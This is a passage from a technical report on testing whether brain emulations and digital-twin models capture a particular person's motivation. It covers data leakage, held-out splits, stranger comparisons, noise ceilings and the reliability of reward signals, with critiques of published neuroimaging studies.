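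The low score in the subcortex matters more for motivation than the average does, because the subcortex includes the ventral striatum, one of the two areas where value signals are most consistent across studies. A correlation of 0.37 means the simulated signal accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the real one.

### Predicting the ratings

To predict Feng's ratings, the researchers first estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each picture, both in his scans and in the simulation. They then used his real brain responses and ratings to train a decoder, a formula that turns a pattern of brain activity into a rating. The decoder was a weighted sum of voxel responses, fitted with LASSO, which gives most voxels a weight of zero. When they applied the decoder to the simulated responses, the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.575.

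Lu and colleagues describe a single set of 30 trials and do not mention holding any out of training, so the decoder appears to have been trained on the same 30 ratings it later predicted. The simulated responses were not independent either, because they came from a current that the researchers had estimated from the same task scans. Information about the answers could therefore have leaked into the test through both the decoder's training and the estimated current.

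The two routes could also reinforce each other. Any decoder trained on 30 trials will partly fit the noise in those trials. If ten of its weights belonged to voxels unrelated to pleasantness, it would still "explain" about 10/29 of the variation in its training ratings, a correlation of about 0.59. In the visual cortex, the simulation reproduces Feng's signal at 0.98, including the noise. If the decoder relied on voxels in or near that region, the researchers were testing it on something close to a copy of its training data. The leakage might have a larger or smaller effect than in this example, depending on which voxels LASSO selected. The model may have captured something about what Feng liked, but this design can't separate that from the leakage.

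The result is also less precise than the paper suggests. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n trials is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.575 and 30 trials, z is 0.655 and the standard error is 0.192. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.77. The published interval is 0.435 to 0.688, which is what one standard error in each direction gives. An interval that narrow should contain the true value only about 68 percent of the time. The interval published for the correlation of 0.678 across regions is too narrow in the same way. It runs from 0.624 to 0.725, but should run from about 0.57 to 0.76.

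Even the corrected interval accounts only for chance, not for leakage. Holding back ten of the 30 trials for testing would have removed the first route for leakage, but a correlation of 0.575 across ten trials would have an interval from −0.09 to 0.88. A convincing test would therefore need many more pictures.

The task included neutral and positive pictures, and almost anyone would rate the positive ones higher. A decoder that could only tell the two groups apart would predict Feng's ratings fairly well, and probably a stranger's too. The researchers could not check whether the model predicted his ratings better than other people's because they had only one participant, and using more pictures would not solve this problem. They acknowledge more generally that a good fit to BOLD signals is of limited use for validating the model's neuroscientific value.

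### Testing digital twins against drug scans

A more recent preprint, *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026), avoids some of these problems. It describes models of many people, each combining one person's anatomy with their brain activity during a task. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the models' excitatory and inhibitory synapses, the activity of one network, which they link to symptoms across several mental illnesses, rose in some people's models and fell in others. They used these simulated responses to predict how people's symptoms would develop. In independent functional MRI data from people who had taken a drug, the network's response depended on its state beforehand, as it had in the simulations.

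This is a better test than replaying a fitted series, because the drug scans were independent of the models and the prediction concerns an intervention. But the prediction that the response depends on the starting point could hold without any drug effect, since people whose network is unusually active in one scan tend to be closer to average in the next. The comparison therefore needs a placebo scan to be persuasive. The data would test the individual models only if the researchers had modelled the same people who took the drug. Otherwise, the agreement supports a general rule about brains. For a useful version of this test, the engineers would need a drug scan of the woman herself that they had kept out of the fitting.

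### Scoring a model against strangers

The Fudan team could not tell whether their model of Feng captured anything specific to Feng. Researchers with models of many people can check this by scoring each person's model against everyone else's recordings, a test called a stranger comparison in this report. A model that fits strangers as well as its own subject has captured only human brains in general and nothing specific to that person.

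Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, made this comparison with resting scans of 100 healthy young adults. They divided each person's cortex into 100 regions and modelled every region as an oscillator on the verge of oscillating by itself. The connections came from the person's own diffusion scan. Starting from those anatomical strengths, they adjusted each connection separately:

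new strength = old strength + ε × (real correlation − simulated correlation)

The correlations measure how closely the signals in the two connected regions rise and fall together, and ε is a small number that keeps each step short. A second, smaller term does the same for time-delayed correlations. The researchers repeated the adjustment until the fit stopped improving, and never added a connection that was missing from the diffusion scan.

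Most earlier models of this type allowed only positive connections, so activity in one region could only raise activity in its neighbours. Luppi and colleagues also allowed negative connections, through which an active region suppresses another, and about a quarter of the connections in the human models became negative.

| Average over 100 people | Positive connections only | Negative connections allowed |
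|---|---|---|
| Fit to the person's own scans | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Own fit minus fit to other people | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Fit to other people (by subtraction) | 0.35 | 0.43 |

A person's own model fits their scans at 0.74, but the average stranger's model would score 0.43 on the same scans (last row), so only part of the 0.74 reflects a likeness to that particular person. Of the 0.23 that the negative connections added, 0.08 also appears when the models are tested on strangers' scans, and 0.15 is specific to the person.

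Luppi and colleagues calculated all of these figures from the same scans they had used for fitting, which makes the comparison with strangers much too easy to pass. A program that only stored each person's table of correlations, without modelling anything, would fit its own subject perfectly and everyone else less well. It would therefore pass by a larger margin than any real model.

Their animal data give another reason for caution. They fitted the same kind of model to ten mice, and the difference between own fit and stranger fit was 0.47, considerably larger than in humans. Yet the mice came from a single inbred strain, and every mouse model used the same wiring map. Some of the difference may reflect real individuality, and the mice also had longer scans and better fits overall. But some of it probably reflects whatever was going on in each mouse's brain during its scan, and comparing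 models on the scans they were fitted to counts that as individuality too.

### The case against overfitting

Luppi and colleagues anticipated the charge of overfitting and argue against it at length, partly on the grounds that allowing negative connections also improved the fit to other people's scans. A model that had only learned the noise in one person's scans should not get better at matching other people's. This is a good argument that the negative connections capture something general about brains, but it can't show that the person-specific part of the fit is real.

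Each human model has one adjustable parameter for each connection in the diffusion scan. With 100 regions and 20 to 25 percent of possible connections present, the model has roughly 2,000 to 2,500 parameters, fitted to 4,950 distinct correlations and their delayed versions. Allowing negative values widens each parameter's range but adds no parameters. The positive-only model still fitted worse than the model with negative connections when the researchers gave it a wider range, or more than twice as many connections to adjust. The model with negative connections also still did better when they added a penalty for large connection strengths, a common safeguard against overfitting.

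They also ran a version of the false-target test suggested earlier. They shifted each region's signal forwards or backwards in time by a random amount, which keeps each signal intact but destroys the coordination between regions. Their model fitted the real scans significantly better than the shifted ones, so it is not flexible enough to fit any set of signals equally well.

In the most relevant check, the researchers split each person's recording in two, fitted a model to the first half, and compared it with the second. The fit remained high, and the models still matched their own subjects better than other subjects. This difference was again larger for the version with negative connections. Because the second half was not used for fitting, these results make it unlikely that the models had learned mostly momentary noise.

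The result leaves open whether the models had learned lasting features of the person or her condition on the day, because both halves of the data came from the same scan. The project that supplied the data had scanned its participants in two sessions. A person who is sleepy, hungry or lying with her head at a slight angle in the first half of a scan is usually still so in the second. That matters little for a study of how brains are organised, but it would matter a great deal to engineers who wanted to know what a person generally wants rather than what she wanted at the time of the scan.

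The split-half result also needs a benchmark. Researchers can compare the correlation table from the first half of the recording directly with the one from the second half, without using a model. This comparison gives some idea of the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could be expected to reach. It would also show how much the model adds. If the first-half table resembles the second half as closely as the model does, the model has only reproduced individual features already in the data.

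### Can the fitting recover the right connections?

A model can predict a person's unseen scans and still have the wrong parameters (see the discussion of degeneracy). Luppi and colleagues tested for this by generating artificial BOLD signals from a fitted model, whose parameters they knew, and fitting a new model to those signals. For most people, the recovered connections correlated with the true ones at about 0.85 or higher. When the true connections were all positive, the fitting did not produce negative ones.

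This result looks far better than the 30 fits by Wischnewski and colleagues, which matched one person's scans about equally well with very different parameters. Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast. Wischnewski and colleagues started each search at a random point and had to find every region's frequency, while Luppi and colleagues measured the frequencies from the scans and always started from the anatomical connections. Using the same starting point makes the answers more consistent, and also more accurate if the anatomy is a good guide. But consistency does not rule out other answers that would also fit. The artificial scans also came from the model's own equations, and a real brain follows different ones.

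Some of the better evidence comes from properties that the researchers did not fit, such as how much the overall synchrony between regions varies over time. Models with only positive connections swung between extremes, sometimes approaching total synchrony, whereas models with negative connections stayed closer to real brains. The researchers also compared the activity at each moment with 123 maps of mental functions, such as attention and imagery, compiled from thousands of published studies. The average best match rose from 0.29 to 0.35 when they allowed negative connections, closer to the level in real brains. Both versions fell short of real brains on a measure of how much information pairs of regions carry jointly but not separately.

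These successes make it more plausible that the models capture something about how brains work. But the results are group averages, so they do not show that one person's model reproduces what is distinctive about that person's dynamics.

### What stays the same about a person

A person's brain activity changes with sleep, drugs and tasks, so a model of the person has to separate lasting features from temporary ones. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* (Schwamb, Yu and Ching, 2025) built individual models from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. The data came from 20 people given the anaesthetic propofol, with about seven minutes of recording per person at each of four stages: awake, mildly sedated, moderately sedated, and mildly sedated again.

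Their model gives each person one set of connections, W, and multiplies it by a different set of factors, M, at each stage:

connection strengths at a given stage = W × M for that stage

W represents what stays the same about the person, and M represents what the drug does. The researchers kept M simple, reasoning that chemical modulators act diffusely across the brain. They did not let it turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. Dopamine is also a modulator, so it might help to divide a model of motivation in a similar way, with one part for the person and another for hunger, tiredness or medication.

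Like the Fudan team, Schwamb and colleagues used a Kalman filter, the statistical method behind the corrections described earlier, but more strictly. They applied it to a short stretch of data to estimate the brain's state at that moment, then let the model run freely, compared its forecast with the EEG that followed, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. The connection strengths stay constant throughout each stage, so nobody can steer the model by changing them from moment to moment.

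Schwamb and colleagues conclude that their models are accurate, individualised and reliable. One way to test the last two claims is to fit two models to separate parts of one person's data and compare the models. If they agree, the fitting is reliable. If they also agree more closely than models of two different people do, the fitting has captured something individual. Models of different people should be fairly similar too, since human brains have a lot in common and the researchers imposed the same structure on every model, for example by allowing inhibitory connections only within a region.

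Luppi and colleagues fitted separate models to the two halves of each person's scan. In humans, the fitted connections correlated at more than 0.80 between halves. They take this as a sign that the fitting finds the true structure. However, both fits started from the same diffusion scan and could change only the connections it contained. The result would be more informative alongside the correlation between models of two different people. A correlation of 0.80 within a person would be strong evidence of individuality if different people's models correlated at 0.3, but weak evidence if they correlated at 0.75.

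### A stranger comparison for value signals

The engineers in the opening case could run a stranger comparison on the woman's value signals, but it would be more complicated than one using resting scans because value signals depend on what the researcher offers. If the woman chose between 20 dollars today and 40 dollars next month while the strangers chose between snacks, an emulation of her would fit her own recordings better for reasons unrelated to her motives. The strangers would need to have seen the same offers, preferably in the same order.

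The choice of strangers also matters, because part of the value signal is common to almost anyone who likes money. An emulation of a patient woman would easily beat a very impatient stranger. Beating people her age who discount the future at nearly the same rate would be much better evidence that the emulation had captured her in particular.

Scoring her emulation against other people's recordings requires only one emulation, but it is a weaker test than scoring other people's emulations against her recordings, because recordings vary in quality. If she lay very still in the scanner, her data would be cleaner than most, and almost any model would fit them better than it fitted other people's. Luppi and colleagues could average over 100 models and 100 sets of scans, which largely cancels out such differences, but this isn't possible with a single emulation.

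Scoring other people's emulations against her recordings avoids the problem, because every model is then tested on the same data with the same noise. The engineers would have to build and fit several emulations of other people, using the same procedure and the same amount of data. An easier substitute would be to keep the woman's wiring, refit only the adjustable parameters to each stranger's value signals, and score all the versions on recordings of hers that were not used in the fitting. That would test whether fitting to her signals had captured anything specific to her, but not whether her wiring had.

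## How should recordings be divided and scored?

Holding recordings back only helps if the remaining ones don't reveal the answers. Suppose the woman in the opening case made choices in the scanner on six days, a few weeks apart, with several runs, or unbroken stretches of scanning, each day. The engineers could reserve a random fifth of the individual scans or the whole sixth day, but an emulation with quite different wants from hers could easily pass a test on the random scans.

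### From the weakest split to the strongest

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises researchers to divide their data according to what will be new when the model is used. A researcher who cuts EEG recordings from 30 people into 600 short segments still has only 30 independent cases for testing a claim about new people. The engineers want to know how the woman would have responded on days when nobody scanned her, so 600 trials spread over six days are closer to six independent cases than to 600.

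The table lists the main ways to divide her recordings, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What the engineers hold back | What could still make an unfaithful emulation match |
|---|---|
| Random time points | The BOLD signal changes so slowly that neighbouring scans are nearly the same |
| Whole trials | Neighbouring trials share slow drift, and their blood responses overlap |
| Whole runs | Her mood, hunger and head position were the same all day |
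| Sessions on other days | The emulation has learned her response to each offer, and the offers repeat |
| New offers | Its formula for value is right only near the offers already fitted |
| New tasks | It tracks arousal or attention, which rise with value in both tasks |
| Another kind of recording | Its circuit is wrong but behaves like hers until something disturbs it |
| Responses to an intervention | Most people would react in the same way |

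The order is rough, and the engineers can combine several of these splits. New offers from the first day would still reflect the same mood as that day's fitted trials, so new offers from a different day would make a better test. The exponential emulation described earlier, which matched her on every offer with a 30-day delay, would pass the first four splits in the table and fail only when the held-out recordings included a much longer delay.

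Holding out random time points can be badly misleading, although it gives the fitted and held-out data the same mix of conditions. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, where they reanalysed scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had used the language model GPT2-XL to predict these scans and had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set.

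Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used no information about language, only which passage each scan belonged to and how close together the scans were. When they split sentences randomly between training and test data, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 81.5 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 percent in the other. When they kept passages whole, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, so leakage from the random split had also changed which layers looked most like a brain.

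Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, compared three ways of dividing scans of people listening to stories. Scores were highest when they assigned scans at random, lower when they held back unbroken blocks, and lowest when they also discarded the scans at the edges of each block. In two of their datasets, predictions kept improving as they included words heard up to 9 to 12 seconds earlier. Engineers who split a run into blocks should probably discard at least that many seconds of data at every boundary.

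### New data and unfitted properties

All the splits so far keep some data out of the fitting. *Generative Models for Network Neuroscience* (Betzel and Bassett, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of check for models that generate wiring diagrams of brains. In the first, researchers test how well parameters fitted to one network predict another. In the second, they look for properties that the model provides "for free", because nobody optimised it to have them.

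In one of their examples, two nodes are less likely to connect the further apart they are. The model's networks are also highly clustered, meaning that a node's neighbours tend to connect with each other, although clustering isn't part of the wiring rule. For an emulation, predicting another day of the same choices would be a check of the first kind. If the engineers had fitted only the size of the simulated woman's brain responses, a check of the second kind might be how long she hesitates between two offers.

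The first kind mainly detects overfitting, while the second is more likely to expose a wrong mechanism. This difference matters for a current dispute in neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on AI models trained on vast amounts of brain data, and that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will explain how brains work.

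Unfitted properties can be too easy to reproduce, however. Betzel and Bassett warn that many measures of a network are correlated, so a model fitted to one may match another almost automatically. An emulation that reproduces the value of every offer will also reproduce most of the woman's choices, since people usually choose the offer they value more. The engineers can check for this by building several unfaithful emulations that match the fitted recordings and counting how many also reproduce the unfitted property. If nearly all of them do, reproducing that property adds almost no evidence of faithfulness beyond the fit itself.

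### Slow drift

Holding back whole trials is not enough if something besides the offers makes neighbouring trials alike. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues investigated a well-known study in which six people looked at 2,000 pictures from 40 categories. The original researchers showed all 50 pictures from one category in a block before moving on to the next. They trained a program to name the category from about half a second of EEG, and reported that it was right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

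Li and colleagues obtained about 93 percent accuracy with the original team's software and data. After they filtered out the slowest parts of the signal, accuracy fell to between 30 and 32 percent. When they made new recordings that mixed pictures from different categories within each block, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave every picture in a mixed block the same arbitrary label, and without filtering, their programs recovered these labels almost perfectly. The programs had learned to recognise the block from slow changes in the EEG, which worked because every test trial came from a block that was also in the training data.

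The original researchers disputed this in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They found only small correlations over time in their own data and concluded that these contributed little to the accuracy. They blamed the larger drift in the new recordings on long sessions without breaks. Filtering is also an imperfect test, because it can remove responses to the pictures along with the drift. But each person in the original study saw each category in only one block, so no way of dividing one person's recordings could separate the effect of category from the effect of block.

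The same mistake would be permanent in the woman's case. If the experimenters had offered her small sums in the morning and large ones in the afternoon, the engineers could never tell a response to the amount of money from a response to the time of day. The experimenters have to mix the offers and repeat them on different days while she is alive.

### Choosing regions with the test data

Engineers can also leak information before they fit anything, by using all the scans to decide which parts of the brain to score. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They scanned people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used every run to select the voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, and only then divided the data into odd runs for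 training and even runs for testing.

A simple program could identify both the judgement and the type of object from the test runs with over 90 percent accuracy. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. Out of many thousands of voxels, some will by chance differ between conditions in the same way in odd and even runs, and the researchers had selected these. When they selected voxels with independent data instead, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75 percent for the type of object, so only the second finding was real.

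Kriegeskorte and colleagues then examined 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 42 percent of them. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the affected analysis was not always central and the distortion may often have been small.

Engineers would make the same mistake if they searched all six days of the woman's scans for her strongest value signals. They could instead choose the regions using only the fitted days, or use the two areas that Bartra and colleagues identified from other people's scans, which can't contain the noise in hers.

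### Steps that seem harmless

Before scoring the model, researchers clean and rescale the recordings, discard some measurements and estimate various quantities. Any of these steps can leak information from the held-out recordings into the model if researchers apply it to the whole dataset at once.

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of several such mistakes. In one dataset, the researchers predicted young people's attention problems from resting brain scans. With correct methods, predictions and real scores correlated at 0.01, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers used everyone's data to choose which brain connections to include, the correlation rose to 0.48. The same mistake raised the correlation for age only from 0.80 to 0.83. Leakage therefore inflates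 results most when the true signal is weak, as value signals in a single person's scans may be.

Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used the whole dataset to remove the effects of other variables, the correlations fell by 0.02 to 0.09. The effect also depends on whether the processing step uses the answers. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examined models that detect Parkinson's disease from gene activity. It reported that choosing genes by how much they varied across all patients caused no inflation, but choosing them by their association with the diagnosis raised accuracy from 0.71 to nearly perfect. Even steps that don't use the answers are not always safe, as Moscovich and Rosset showed in work that *bioLeak* (2026) cites.

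For an emulation, the riskiest steps are probably the ones that turn neural activity into value signals. If the engineers estimate the delay of the woman's blood response from all six days, their forward model contains information about the sixth. The Fudan team avoided this kind of leak in its two-scan shift, but apparently not in its decoder. The engineers also have to hold out the woman's choices from the sixth day, along with her scans from that day, because using those choices to estimate her discount rate, k, would change the value signals on the days used for fitting.

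### Nested cross-validation

Engineers will usually want to try several ways of fitting, such as different penalties on large changes to the synapses. They can't use the final test to choose between them, and they may not have enough recordings to set aside one part for choosing and another for testing. Nested cross-validation is a way of doing both with the same recordings. With six days of scans, it works like this:

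1. Set one day aside as the outer test.
2. Take the other five days. Fit every candidate method to four of them and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each of the five has served as the inner test.
3. Choose the method with the best average score and refit it to all five days.
4. Score the result on the day set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other days as the outer test, and average the six scores.

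The engineers must also redo every other step that depends on the data, including the choice of regions and the estimates of k and the blood response, each time they fit. With K outer tests, J inner tests and C candidate methods, the number of fits is

K × (J × C + 1)

Four candidate methods and six days would require 6 × (5 × 4 + 1) = 126 fits. That many is easy for a regression but could be impossible for an emulation that takes weeks to fit.

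Nested cross-validation produces six slightly different emulations and estimates how well the fitting procedure works on average, but the engineers want to know how well the one emulation they intend to run works. The procedure also uses every day for fitting at some point, which leaves no untouched recordings for testing that emulation. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting may add little when researchers have specified a model completely and can test it once on enough untouched data. A sensible compromise would be to choose methods by cross-validation on five days, build one final emulation, and test it on the sixth.

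### How high could a perfect emulation score?

Even a perfect emulation would not match a scan perfectly, because some of what the scanner records would be different if the woman faced the same offers again. To estimate the noise ceiling that results, the engineers need two recordings of her responses to the same offers. Each can be written as

recording = repeatable response + noise

The correlation between the two recordings is their reliability, which equals the share of the variance that is repeatable. A perfect emulation would produce the repeatable response and none of the noise, so its expected correlation with either recording is

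noise ceiling = √reliability

If the reliability is 0.5, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because noise affects both signals when two recordings are compared, but only one when the emulation is compared with a recording.

Suppose the engineers report a correlation of 0.95 with the recording they fitted. Over many trials, an emulation that captured only her repeatable responses could score no higher than 0.71, so theirs must also have fitted some of the noise. On the same assumptions, it would score at most about 0.63 on a fresh recording, which is worse than the 0.71 a perfect emulation would score.

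The calculation assumes that the noise in one recording is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the repeatable response, that both recordings are equally noisy, and that the woman's underlying response did not change between them. If both recordings come from one session, slow drift can make them agree for reasons unrelated to the offers. The ceiling will then be too high, and a good emulation will seem to fall short. If she grew bored or changed her mind between the recordings, the ceiling will be too low. Noise can also include real brain activity that doesn't recur, such as a passing thought. If the emulation has random activity of its own, the engineers should average its results over many runs before scoring it.

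Averaging repeated recordings raises the ceiling. Two recordings with a reliability of 0.5 have an average with a reliability of

2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it gives a new ceiling of about 0.82.

Researchers often divide a model's score by the ceiling, so that 1 means as good as possible. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, also correct for unreliability in the fitted model by fitting it separately to two halves of the data and comparing the predictions. This estimates how well the model would do with unlimited recordings, which is useful for comparing theories of the brain. The same correction would be too generous to an emulation, because if noise in the woman's scans has distorted the emulation's synapses, the engineers will be running those distortions too. The engineers should therefore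 correct only for noise in the test recordings.

Correlation has another weakness, which is that it ignores size. An emulation whose responses to money were exactly twice as strong as the woman's would reach the full noise ceiling. Feghhi and colleagues used a stricter score:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always predicting the training average)

If there were no noise and responses were measured from their average, the emulation with doubled responses would have an R² of 0, no better than predicting her average response every time. Engineers who care how strongly she wanted things should report both scores. They would still need a separate measurement of her blood response.

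### Why differences between people are the wrong yardstick

Feather and colleagues propose the NeuroAI Turing Test as a general standard for models of the brain. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its conversation can't be distinguished from a person's. To pass the new test, a model must behave like a human or an animal, and its internal activity must differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

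To apply it, researchers choose a similarity measure and calculate it between every pair of individuals, then between the model and each individual. They correct both sets of results for noise and compare them statistically. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model is not systematically further from the individuals than they are from each other. Some models are close to passing on common tests of vision, at about 90 percent of the similarity between animals. In part of the frontal cortex of monkeys, the best models are still far from passing.

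A model may pass this test simply because a small study has too little data to show a significant difference. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient, and recommend collecting larger datasets and trying several measures. A more basic problem for an emulation is that a perfect copy of another woman's brain should pass too. Judging a model of mouse cortex by the range among mice creates the same problem.

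An example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose two recordings of the woman on different days correlate at 0.64, so the noise ceiling is 0.8. Recordings of other people facing the same offers are equally reliable but correlate with hers at only 0.32. Dividing by the reliability gives 0.5 as the similarity between her repeatable responses and theirs. These are the scores to expect against one of her recordings:

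| What the engineers compare with her recording | Expected correlation | After correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's recording | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| A perfect emulation of that other person | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| A perfect emulation of the woman | 0.80 | 1.0 |

An emulation that scores 0.40 resembles her as much as a typical stranger does. Without the correction, it would seem to resemble her more than other people do, because their recordings contain scanner noise that an emulation can leave out. To show that the emulation has captured her in particular, the engineers need a score close to 0.8. They can calculate that figure only if she repeated the same offers on different days.

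Feather and colleagues write that research of this kind does not usually aim to emulate a brain in every biological detail, and that matching the individual may matter more for brain-computer interfaces. They add that similarity between brains is usually lower than the ceiling calculated from one person's repeated data. Their test could still be useful as a minimum requirement, since an emulation that resembles the person being emulated less than strangers do has plainly failed.

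### How small tests mislead

A score from a few trials can be far from the score the emulation would reach over many. A correlation of 0.5 over 30 trials has a 95 percent interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, by the method used earlier for the Fudan team's ratings. With an interval that wide, the engineers could not tell whether their emulation was barely related to the woman's responses or almost perfect. The noise ceiling is also uncertain. If they had estimated her reliability as 0.5 from the same number of trials, the ceiling could plausibly be from 0.41 to 0.85.

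Even these intervals are too narrow if neighbouring trials resemble each other. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the mistake of counting related measurements as independent. Lazic found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of Nature Neuroscience and suspected it in another 36 percent. If adjacent trials correlate at 0.5 in both the recording and the emulation, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, a standard correction shows that 30 trials carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval then runs from 0.04 to 0.78.

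About 220 independent trials would narrow it to between 0.39 and 0.59. A person can make that many choices in a few hours of scanning, but if she makes them all on one day, the result will be a precise estimate only of how well the emulation matches her that day.

### Baselines and pass marks

Scores should also be compared with a simple baseline. Earlier researchers had found that even an untrained language model, with random parameters, predicts brain activity surprisingly well, and some speculated that its architecture was naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested this idea on the reading scans using two simple measurements, the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. Together these predicted the scans better than any combination that included the untrained model. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a similar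 failure to test new claims against existing knowledge affected more than 3,000 studies over a decade. Rubinov suggests building that knowledge into benchmark models and requiring new proposals to outperform them.

For the woman's value signals, one baseline should respond to the amount of money and ignore the delay. Another should discount at k = 0.01, the single rate Kable and Glimcher tried for everyone. The engineers should also compare the emulation with a version that has scrambled wiring but is fitted in the same way, and with models of other people. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses further controls that would detect slow drift, including random features that change as gradually as the real ones and signals shifted in time.

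The engineers have to choose these baselines, the regions, the scoring method and the pass mark before they see any results, or they could keep the choices that happen to favor their emulation. Suppose an unfaithful emulation has a 5 percent chance of passing any one version of the test. If the engineers can try ten independent versions and report the best, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real versions would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody could say by how much.

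Fixing the pass mark in advance also lets the engineers work out whether the test is worth running. Suppose the noise ceiling is 0.71, and they set the pass mark at 0.6 to tell a perfect emulation from an unfaithful one whose expected score is 0.5.

| Independent trials | Perfect emulation fails | Unfaithful emulation passes | A pass multiplies the odds of faithfulness by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 23% | about 4 |
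| 220 | 0.3% | 1.7% | about 58 |

The last column uses the earlier odds calculation and assumes that these two emulations are the only possibilities. An unfaithful emulation with an expected score of 0.65 would usually pass with either number of trials, so the engineers also have to decide beforehand how small a difference in motivation they need to detect. If they set the pass mark after seeing their emulation score 0.58, they would be tempted to choose 0.55, and none of these error rates would apply.

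## Which recordings of motivation should be reserved?

Even if the engineers divide and score the recordings properly, a sealed session is of little use when the task would have produced much the same responses in anyone. What the woman did in the scanner matters as much as which days they hold back. A recording is worth reserving if it meets four conditions:

1. The engineers can't deduce it from the recordings they fitted. If a discount curve fitted to her other days already predicts it, an emulation could predict it too without resembling her brain.
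2. It would have come out differently if she had wanted other things, or had wanted the same things more or less strongly.
3. It is reliable in her, and not only in the average of many people.
4. It dates from shortly before someone preserved or scanned her brain.

The last condition matters because an emulation of a woman who died at 80 should want what she wanted at 80. If all her recordings date from her fifties, a faithful emulation could fail the test. Linssen and Koene describe a similar problem after the upload. They expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift once the biological body is gone, and see this as a reason to run the first tests straight away.

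### How steady is one person's reward signal?

Reliability in one person is probably the hardest condition to meet. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (Mattoni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 usable sessions from four people, usually scanned every three or four days. In one task, the colour of a circle showed participants whether a fast button press could win them 3 dollars or nothing. The researchers measured how much more strongly the brain responded to the circle that signalled a possible win than to the other circle. In a second task, participants guessed whether the number on a card was above or below five.

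Within a single run, the signal was fairly consistent. When the researchers split the first task's trials into random halves, the two halves correlated at about 0.6, and including more than about 25 reward trials improved consistency little. The signal was much less consistent between sessions. For the ventral striatum, the share of variation that lay between people, rather than between one person's sessions, ranged from near 0 to 0.15. A pattern of reward activity spread over the brain was more consistent, at 0.10 to 0.35.

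By the Spearman–Brown formula, a measure with a reliability of 0.10 would need 21 sessions to reach 0.7, while one with a reliability of 0.35 would need between four and five. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* reports that brain signals in a task measuring how reward-linked cues change people's actions had reliabilities of at least 0.47 within a session but below 0.4 between sessions. *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* reports moderate reliability over about 90 days in healthy people and poor reliability in patients, possibly because the patients found their second visit less stressful.

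Mattoni and colleagues think the signal changes mainly because people themselves change. Mood and alertness explained between 8 and 20 percent of the variation within a person on average, depending on the task and the measure, and 31 percent in one case. Most of the variation therefore remains unexplained, and four people are too few to show what is typical. Still, the finding suggests that the second and third conditions conflict, because a signal that responds to changes in how much someone wants a reward will probably also vary from day to day.

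Experimenters should therefore record the woman's mood, sleep, hunger and medication before every session, so that the engineers can try to put the emulation in a comparable state. They should also measure the reliability of the exact score they plan to use. Mattoni and colleagues' figures describe one number per session, the average extra response to reward. On a good day, the woman's striatum might respond more strongly to every offer, while the order of the offers from weakest to strongest response stays the same. In that case, the engineers could learn from a few sessions which offers she wanted most, but they would need many more to learn how strongly she wanted each one.

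### Looking at things before choosing them

The woman could look at pictures of snacks or films in the scanner and choose between them only afterwards. The scanner would then record her response to each item before she had compared it with anything or planned which button to press.

In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a well-known experiment of this kind that Levy and colleagues published in 2011. Participants looked at 20 items, including CDs, DVDs and lottery tickets, and later chose between every possible pair, twice. They chose the item that had produced more brain activity 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the items furthest apart when ranked by a person's brain activity, the figure was 83 percent.

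Webb and colleagues found a large amount of measurement error in the scans. An item's price and Amazon star rating predicted people's choices about 65 percent of the time, better than their own brain activity did. Adding brain activity to these raised the figure to about 70 percent. But when the researchers analysed people individually, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex significantly predicted choices for only six of 12 people.

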